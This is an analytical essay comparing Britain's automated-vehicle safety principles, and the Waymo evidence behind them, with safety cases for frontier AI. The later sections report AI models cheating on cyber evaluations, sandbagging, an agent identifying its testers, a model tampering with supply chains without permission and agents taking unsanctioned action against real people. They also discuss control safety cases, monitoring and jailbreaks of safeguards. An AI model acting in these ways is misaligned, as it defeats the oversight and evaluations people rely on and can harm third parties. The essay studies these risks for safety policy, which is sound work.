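Cruise's crash report left out that its car had dragged the victim. Section 24 covers this sort of omission, because the missing fact would change a reasonable observer's view of how safely the cars drive. Section 25 would probably not have applied, since the woman's injuries came before the report. It could have applied if Cruise had kept its permit and a second car had dragged someone else.

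These offences give a company a strong reason to be honest about what it knows, but they do less about hazards it has never looked for, which investigators have to find. The Act provides for statutory inspectors, separate from the enforcement process, and many respondents to the Department for Transport supported no-blame investigations that let the industry learn from each incident. Section 22 also encourages people to answer official notices candidly, because prosecutors generally cannot use their answers against them, except in cases about false or withheld information.

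The public may learn much less than the regulator, because section 42 makes it an offence to pass on information that a company has supplied under these rules unless the company consents or the law allows disclosure.

### The ten principles

Section 2 of the Act requires the Secretary of State to explain, in a statement of safety principles, how officials will judge whether a vehicle is "acceptably safe". The principles must aim to ensure that authorised vehicles are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and that roads in Great Britain are safer than they would be without those vehicles. The Secretary of State must consult industry, road users and road-safety groups, and both Houses of Parliament must approve the statement before any vehicle can be authorised. Section 1 requires the Secretary of State to have "particular regard" to the statement, so it carries significant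 weight but does not set a fixed threshold for authorisation.

The Department for Transport published a draft of the statement on 17 June 2026 in its consultation paper *Automated vehicles* (2026). The draft's ten principles fall into roughly three groups.

| Subject | Principles |
|---|---|
| Driving | 1. Follow traffic laws and the Highway Code. 2. Keep control of the vehicle. 3. Predict, detect and respond to hazards. 4. Adapt to road and weather conditions. 5. Behave predictably. |
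| Other people | 6. Improve road safety for all. 7. Interact safely with all road users, particularly those most at risk. 8. Interact safely with emergency services. |
| Limits and place | 9. Drive autonomously only within the limits of the design. 10. Take account of the territory where the vehicle operates. |

A driving instructor could have written most of the first group. Principle 8 covers the kind of obstruction that San Francisco's fire department reported.

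Principle 6 includes avoiding "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". For example, human drivers in an area might injure 60 car occupants, 30 pedestrians and 10 cyclists a year, while an automated fleet doing the same driving would injure 20, 15 and 15. Total injuries would fall by half, from 100 to 50, but injuries to cyclists would rise by half. A test based on the total would favour the fleet. Principle 6 would count against it, though how strongly is unclear because the draft does not define "disproportionate".

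Principle 10 covers evidence as well as design. If a company compares its cars with human drivers, it should use similar places and circumstances, and British drivers who are unimpaired, undistracted and law-abiding. This is a harder benchmark than most published studies use.

### Careful and competent, or safer than that

The Act allows a standard above that of careful and competent drivers, but the draft statement sets the minimum at "equivalent" to them. The Department for Transport argues that this minimum is already safer than the average driver, since the average includes drunk and distracted drivers. The minimum also matches the UN Regulation, and nobody has defined a higher standard that a developer could test against. The department expects that extra British requirements would delay deployment and its safety benefits.

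Critics consider the "competent and careful" standard too low for a machine that never gets tired, and point out that the public expects far more of railways and airlines than of drivers. According to research by DG Cities that the department cites, raising the standard could significantly increase public support. In an earlier government consultation, 56% of respondents favoured "competent and careful" and 39% opposed it.

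Part of the disagreement is about what "equivalent" means for a machine that can detect more than a human driver. Suppose a child runs out from behind a parked van. A careful driver could not have seen the child in time, but the robotaxi's roof sensor detected movement a second earlier and the software ignored it. The car has done as well as a careful human, yet most people would say that it should have stopped. The UN requirement of no unreasonable risk could cover this case, and so could principle 6, under which vehicles should seek to minimise risk. The draft may therefore require more of vehicles than its headline standard suggests.

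### The evidence from Waymo

The argument about delay assumes that automated vehicles are safer than the drivers they would replace. The Department for Transport bases this assumption on two studies of Waymo's cars in the United States.

| Study | Miles | Comparison | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo's peer-reviewed crash study | 56.7 million without a human driver, to January 2025 | Human drivers | 85% in serious-injury crashes; 92% in injury crashes with pedestrians; 82% with cyclists; 82% with motorcycles |
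| Insurance claims study | 25.3 million | The overall driving population | 88% in property damage claims; 92% in bodily injury claims |

The insurance figures are a useful check because people outside Waymo file many of the claims, although Waymo supplied the data. Waymo's mileage had tripled by December 2025, and the IIHS findings support the same conclusion. Waymo's advantage is too large and consistent to dismiss as luck.

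The 85% reduction is also measured against ordinary drivers, which means Waymo's cars crash 15% as often as they do. If careful, sober drivers crashed half as often as the average, Waymo's reduction against them would be 70%. It would disappear only if they crashed 15% as often as the average or less. So the American figures could support even the "careful and competent" standard, if they held in Britain.

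That has yet to be shown. In *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026), the London Assembly Transport Committee was unconvinced that results from American cities would apply to London's complex roads. It also heard from San Francisco's former transport director, Jeff Tumlin, who questioned the operators' safety claims. The department accepts that the findings may not apply to other companies or to Britain. Under the department's principle 10, Waymo could not rely on these studies alone to get its cars authorised.

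### Behaviours or a number

The draft describes safe driving in terms of behaviours, much as a driving test does. The agency that runs British driving tests has worked with the Vehicle Certification Agency, a type-approval authority, to adapt the examiners' framework for automated vehicles. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), Britain also proposed in May 2026 that manufacturers be asked in UN guidance to explain how they apply the "competent and careful" standard, whether through behaviours or a model of a reference driver.

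A driving test works for people partly because examiners can assume that a learner who handles a busy roundabout will also notice the back half of a bus. The San Francisco robotaxi that ran into an articulated bus might well have passed a driving test. The Department for Transport reasons that vehicles which behave like careful and competent drivers will, collectively, be as safe as those drivers. To support that inference for learned software, a company would need evidence from far more situations than an examiner can observe.

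Some people suggested a numerical target instead, such as a fixed percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. The department gives several reasons for refusing:

- British trials are too small to produce statistically significant results soon. By the mileage formula given earlier, a pilot covering 5 million miles a year would need more than 50 years to support a claim about deaths, even at the American rate.
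- A fair benchmark is hard to set, because risk varies between types of road and some police forces' collision records are unreliable.
- Collision figures arrive too late for the authorisation decision.

These are good reasons not to require a numerical threshold before the first cars are authorised, but they are weaker for the annual monitoring. By then the fleet should be producing enough data to measure injuries, though perhaps not deaths. Without a threshold, almost any result could pass as consistent with the principles. Some respondents sensibly proposed assessing the engineering before deployment and comparing the cars with human drivers once they are in service. The department is still working on its monitoring framework and could add thresholds to it.

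### Explainability and cyber resilience

The Department for Transport left two subjects out of the principles because it thinks other parts of the regime suit them better. This is reasonable for cyber resilience, the ability to withstand hacking, because a driving assessment is a poor test of whether an attacker could take over the fleet, and the UN rules include cybersecurity requirements. Some respondents worried that the omission would make security a late compliance exercise instead of part of the design, but the safety management system covers the whole life of the product.

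The department points to separate proposals on cyber security but names none for explainability, meaning how far people can work out why a system acted as it did. On-board recorders will help investigators establish what a car detected and did, but may not reveal why its network mistook one object for another. There is a case for leaving explainability out of a driving standard, since examiners judge human drivers by their conduct, and a strict requirement might exclude some of the best-performing networks. But an investigator who cannot find the cause of a crash will struggle to tell whether the company has fixed it.

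### Progress since the consultation

The consultation closed on 9 September 2026. A day later the industry body ITS UK published its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026), which supported the draft as a "strong and sensible foundation". By early December the government did not appear to have published its response or a final statement.

Passenger services may start sooner under a separate permit scheme. In London, the government issues the permits but needs the consent of Transport for London, which has promised guidance on its criteria but has not given a date. In October, the London Assembly Transport Committee reported that companies hoped to launch driverless services there before the end of the year. These services may therefore start before Parliament has approved the principles for judging them.

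## What carries over to frontier AI and what does not

Britain is fitting safety cases for cars into a system of official approval, whereas frontier AI developers took them up without such a system. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) proposed that a developer write a safety case before each major decision, such as releasing a model. An independent party would review it before it went to the decision-maker, which could be the company's board or a regulator. Feakins and colleagues note that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since included safety cases in their safety policies.

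Buhl and colleagues sketch what such a case might contain. Its objective is to show that the model has less than a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 people or more. It covers a model that anyone with a free account can use, with a margin for a year of improvements in the prompts and tools around it. Once those improvements use up the margin, the developer must write a new case. The main argument is an "inability argument", that the model could not cause serious harm even if it tried, because tests show that it lacks certain dangerous capabilities. In November 2024 Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, published a template for inability arguments about cyberattacks.

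Inability arguments go out of date quickly. *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (Cârlan and colleagues, 2024) addresses this by borrowing safety performance indicators and their thresholds from UL 4600. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the result as a management system that links claims to the current state of the AI system and partly automates revision of the case. Roughly, the developer writes the argument in a form that a program can check, and links each claim to the model version and test results that support it. If the developer retrains the model, or an indicator crosses its threshold, the program flags every claim that depended on the old evidence. People must then repair the argument or withdraw the claim.

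*Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024) explains that UL 4600 distinguishes lagging indicators, which count events that have already happened, from leading indicators, which give warning before a serious loss. The standard does not allow a developer to rely on lagging indicators alone. For a model that might help someone attack a company, the number of break-ins traced to the model would be a lagging indicator, and the model's score on a simulated break-in would be a leading one.

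### A cyber claim between April and December 2026

Suppose a developer claimed in early 2026 that its model, working alone, could not compromise a defended company network. It might argue that the model fails even against a poorly defended network, which is easier to attack. For evidence, the developer could have used The Last Ones, a simulated company network built by the AI Security Institute. An attack on it takes 32 steps, which the institute estimates would take a human 20 hours.

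No model had completed all the steps before April 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did so in three of its ten attempts, according to the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model to succeed a few weeks later. Neither result showed that these models could compromise a defended network, since The Last Ones was small and weakly protected and nobody was watching for intruders. The institute said it could not be sure whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system. But the developers could no longer argue from failure on this easier test. To make the same argument, they would have needed a harder test that the models did fail.

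The institute then built harder networks. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on every attempt, so an inability argument was still possible for that model. But on 1 December the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both Astra models had succeeded in every completed run without human help.

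Even this doesn't strictly refute the inability claim. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was defending the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. But in a safety case, the burden of proof is on the developer. Buhl and colleagues assume that a system is unsafe unless someone argues convincingly otherwise. Within eight months, the inability claim had lost its support, because a developer of either Astra model could no longer point to a failure on the institute's hardest test.

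A leading indicator could have given some warning. In the April results, Claude Opus 4.6 never finished The Last Ones but completed 16 steps on average, against 22 for Mythos Preview. A developer with a threshold at half of the steps would have reopened the claim at Opus 4.6, before any model had finished. That threshold is easy to pick in hindsight, though, and the score depends on how much computing the testers pay for. The institute allowed up to 100 million tokens (small units of text) per attempt, and Mythos Preview was still improving at that limit, so a cheap test will make the model look less capable than it is. An AI developer has to pay for this indicator, whereas a robotaxi fleet produces its indicators in the course of its work.

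Once inability is gone, Buhl and colleagues suggest arguing that safeguards are effective or that the model will not use its capabilities to cause catastrophic harm. OpenAI faced this problem before it released Astra. It could not rule out that the model had reached "Critical" cyber capability, a level that includes carrying out novel attacks on hardened targets given only a high-level goal. It therefore scaled up its testing of safeguards and security controls. In the network example, the developer would now have to claim that people who want to attack a company cannot get enough help from the model to succeed, and support at least four further claims:

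- The safeguards catch requests for help with an attack, including disguised ones.
- Skilled people who spend weeks trying to get round the safeguards will fail.
- Nobody can steal the model and run it without them.
- The model will not start an attack that nobody asked for.

The Zero Energy results provide no evidence about the first two, because the testers had switched off the cyber safeguards. Other work by the institute gives two reasons for doubt, which a developer would need to address. In February 2026 it published an automated technique that finds universal jailbreaks (inputs that defeat a model's safeguards across many kinds of request) even in the best-defended systems. In September it found that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra tampered with software supply chains without permission more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

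### Driving and frontier AI compared

The imaginary company in Leeds can write down the streets, weather and speeds its cars will meet, but a frontier developer cannot list what people will ask of a general-purpose model. Its closest equivalent to an operational design domain is its terms of access, which set who may use the model, with which tools, and under what monitoring. It can enforce these terms, for example by reserving the strongest cyber abilities for vetted security teams. Use within those limits is still open-ended, so developers organise their safety cases by type of harm, with one argument for cyberattacks and another for biological weapons. These cases do not cover harms that nobody thought to include.

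Driving also has a benchmark. British and UN rules compare a car with a competent and careful driver. Frontier AI has no such benchmark, because no human answers millions of strangers' questions on subjects from cookery to network security. Buhl and colleagues use an absolute limit in their sketch. Lee and colleagues describe another approach, in which the developer argues that the system is no worse than some existing baseline. This is reasonable for a single release, but if every model is slightly more dangerous than the last and developers compare each one only with its predecessor, the risk could rise a long way without any model failing the comparison.

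The absolute limit has a different problem, which is that observation alone can't show it has been met. By the mileage formula given earlier, supporting a rate below one event in ten million years with 95% confidence would take about 30 million years without an event. Unlike road injuries, catastrophes are too rare to count, so the evidence has to come from leading indicators and from reasoning about how a catastrophe would happen, and people can disagree about that reasoning for a long time. Smaller cyberattacks are frequent enough to count, so something like fleet monitoring might work for them. But a crash leaves a damaged car in a known place, while the victim of a cyberattack may never find out whether a model helped the attacker, or whose model it was.

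Deliberate misuse weakens the statistical evidence further. If a safeguard fails on one request in a million, ordinary users will rarely encounter the failure, but an attacker can search for it and then use it repeatedly. The risk then depends more on how hard the failure is to find than on how often it occurs. Even the rules for self-driving vehicles treat this kind of risk separately. ISO 21448 excludes deliberate abuse, and Britain's draft principles leave hacking to other parts of the regime.

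Tests of AI models can also mislead in a way that track tests of cars generally don't. In July 2026 the institute reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A few months earlier, an AI agent it had placed in a closed test environment worked out which organisation was running the test. Researchers also worry about sandbagging, where a model performs below its real ability. Sandbagging would especially weaken an inability argument, which relies on low scores as evidence of safety.

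Responsibility is a closer match, at least for models that developers run on their own servers. Such a developer could take on the role that the authorised self-driving entity has in Britain and answer for the model after every update. It can withdraw a model about as fast as a robotaxi company can ground its fleet. Companies that build products on somebody else's model are in a more awkward position. Lee and colleagues point out that the model's owner may update it without notice, so customers may no longer be using the version that the product company tested.

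Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, and nobody can withdraw the copies. In 2026, the AI Security Institute found that two leading open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. It cautioned that this does not predict whether open models will match the more recent jumps in closed models' performance. If they do, stopping one company's release would give defenders some months to prepare, which is useful but achieves much less than taking an unsafe car off the road.

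### The dispute over the method

Feakins and colleagues, who work in safety assurance, think frontier developers have borrowed the idea of a safety case but left out much of the method. In their view, most frontier safety cases justify releasing a model that the developer has already built. They argue that an aircraft's safety comes from engineering decisions throughout its development, not just from passing tests. A proper case would start before training. The developer would list the hazards, eliminate those it could, reduce the rest, and record who accepted the remaining risk. Without these steps, the long record of safety cases in other industries gives little reason to trust them in AI.

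Feakins and colleagues also question the focus on catastrophes. They ask whether a model's pursuit of a goal its developers did not intend becomes a hazard only when it could cause billions of dollars in damage. ISO 26262 grades lesser injuries as well as fatal ones, and they suggest that industry standards for AI could define comparable levels.

Part of this is a complaint about emphasis. Buhl and colleagues mention that some safety cases begin before development and continue through the system's life, but they use release as their main example. Lee and colleagues offer a more substantial reply, stressing that developers discover many of a model's capabilities after training it. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports the institute's view that cyberattack skills increasingly arise as a by-product of general progress in programming and autonomy. An engineer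 can often design a dangerous part out of a machine, but it would be much harder to remove a model's ability to attack networks while keeping its ability to write and repair software.

Feakins and colleagues are still right about when a case should start. In 2026 the institute disclosed that AI agents had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during a routine cyber test. A safety case for releasing a model to customers need not cover testing, which is where this hazard arose.

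*Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) looks for links between the two traditions. Upstream safety work tries to shape how a general-purpose model develops, while downstream safety work traces how one failure causes another in a particular application. Both apply when someone builds a specific product on a general model. For instance, if a robotaxi company used such a model to interpret unusual road scenes, the model developer's test results could support part of the car's safety case, provided that the developer kept the tested version available and gave notice of changes. This approach looks workable for products with a defined purpose, but it helps less with the network attack because the attacker would not write a downstream safety case.

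Buck Shlegeris, who researches how to control AI systems that may be untrustworthy, doubts that safety engineering is the right model. He argues that safety engineers mostly deal with machines made of many parts that they understand, and their main difficulty is complexity. An AI system may have a fairly simple structure around a few components that nobody understands well, and the risks that companies want to address come from an adversary, who may be a hostile user or the AI itself. He describes attempts to adapt safety cases to adversaries as experimental.

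Feakins and colleagues provide some support for Shlegeris, since they observe that safety cases and security cases have historically been separate fields and that moving between them has proved difficult. One reply is that the difficulty reflects how little researchers currently know. If a developer cannot show that its model will not act against it, the people deciding whether to release the model ought to know that, and they would learn it from an honest attempt at a safety case. Shlegeris accepts that a safety case that never treats the AI as an adversary is possible in theory.

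Another reply to Shlegeris's objection is that a safety case can assume an adversary. In a "control" safety case, the developer assumes that the model may be trying to cause harm and argues that monitoring and other restrictions would stop it. Testers gather the evidence by playing the part of a hostile model. The objection is therefore a serious problem for methods that depend on a list of hazards and their frequencies, such as the ASIL grades, but less of a problem for the basic requirement to present a claim, an argument and evidence that outsiders can challenge.

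A further worry is that someone whose job is to argue that a model is safe may stop looking for signs that it isn't. Feakins and colleagues cite Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, who thinks safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and would prefer developers to concentrate on collecting evidence. The usual protection is an outside reviewer, but how much that helps depends on what the reviewer can see and do.

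### Who reviews the argument, and who can stop a release

| Rule | Is a safety argument required? | Who reviews it? | Can the reviewer stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | No, but developers must publish a safety framework | Nobody has to approve the framework | No |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | No, but developers must publish a safety framework | Nobody has to approve the framework | No |
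| Illinois SB 315 | No, but developers face yearly audits from 2028 | An independent auditor | No; the audits are not tied to releases |
| EU code of practice | Yes, in substance | The EU's AI Office | Not in advance, but the European Commission can later restrict or withdraw a model |
| White House accord, September 2026 | No, but companies promise several layers of control | Outside auditors and the company's board | Only the company itself |

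A safety framework sets out how a company manages risk across all its frontier models. A safety case has to show that one model is safe enough, and Buhl and colleagues say it must also justify the framework's thresholds. The state laws mainly require a framework and reports of serious incidents. *New York RAISE Act* (2026), from The Paypers, gives the deadline for these reports as 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. Illinois also requires annual independent audits of large frontier developers, and is the first state to do so, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) from the law firm Morrison Foerster.

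The EU code comes closest to the car rules. A developer that signs it must give the AI Office a report on each covered model, explaining why the risks are acceptable and under what conditions that reasoning would no longer hold. These conditions work much like a safety performance indicator, though without a compulsory threshold. Signing is voluntary, but the binding EU AI Act gives the Commission its power to restrict or withdraw models.

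The White House accord is weaker. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, describe voluntary commitments by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) lists controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight as the accord's four layers. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of the deal as "police yourselves". On 3 December Reuters reported that the companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month, but minimum standards for their internal controls are not due until the end of January.

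Under the UN regulation, an authority reviews the safety case before approving a car. None of these five rules gives anyone outside the company the same power over a frontier model. The argument for creating that power is that a company under pressure may leave out the worst evidence, as Cruise did in its report on a robotaxi crash. But Buhl and colleagues concede that nobody yet knows how to reliably assure the safety of much more capable systems, and that regulators would need far more capacity to review the arguments. A regulator who had to decide anyway might block everything or, under political pressure, approve weak cases. Reviews would also have to be quick, because evidence can go out of date within months, as it did in the network example.

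Britain can suspend a vehicle's authorisation on suspicion while officials investigate. That power might be easier to copy for frontier AI than approval in advance. The regulator would need only a specific reason for doubt, such as a failed safeguard test, and the developer of a hosted model could comply with a suspension the same day. The AI Security Institute could supply that kind of evidence, but its work with Anthropic and OpenAI is voluntary.
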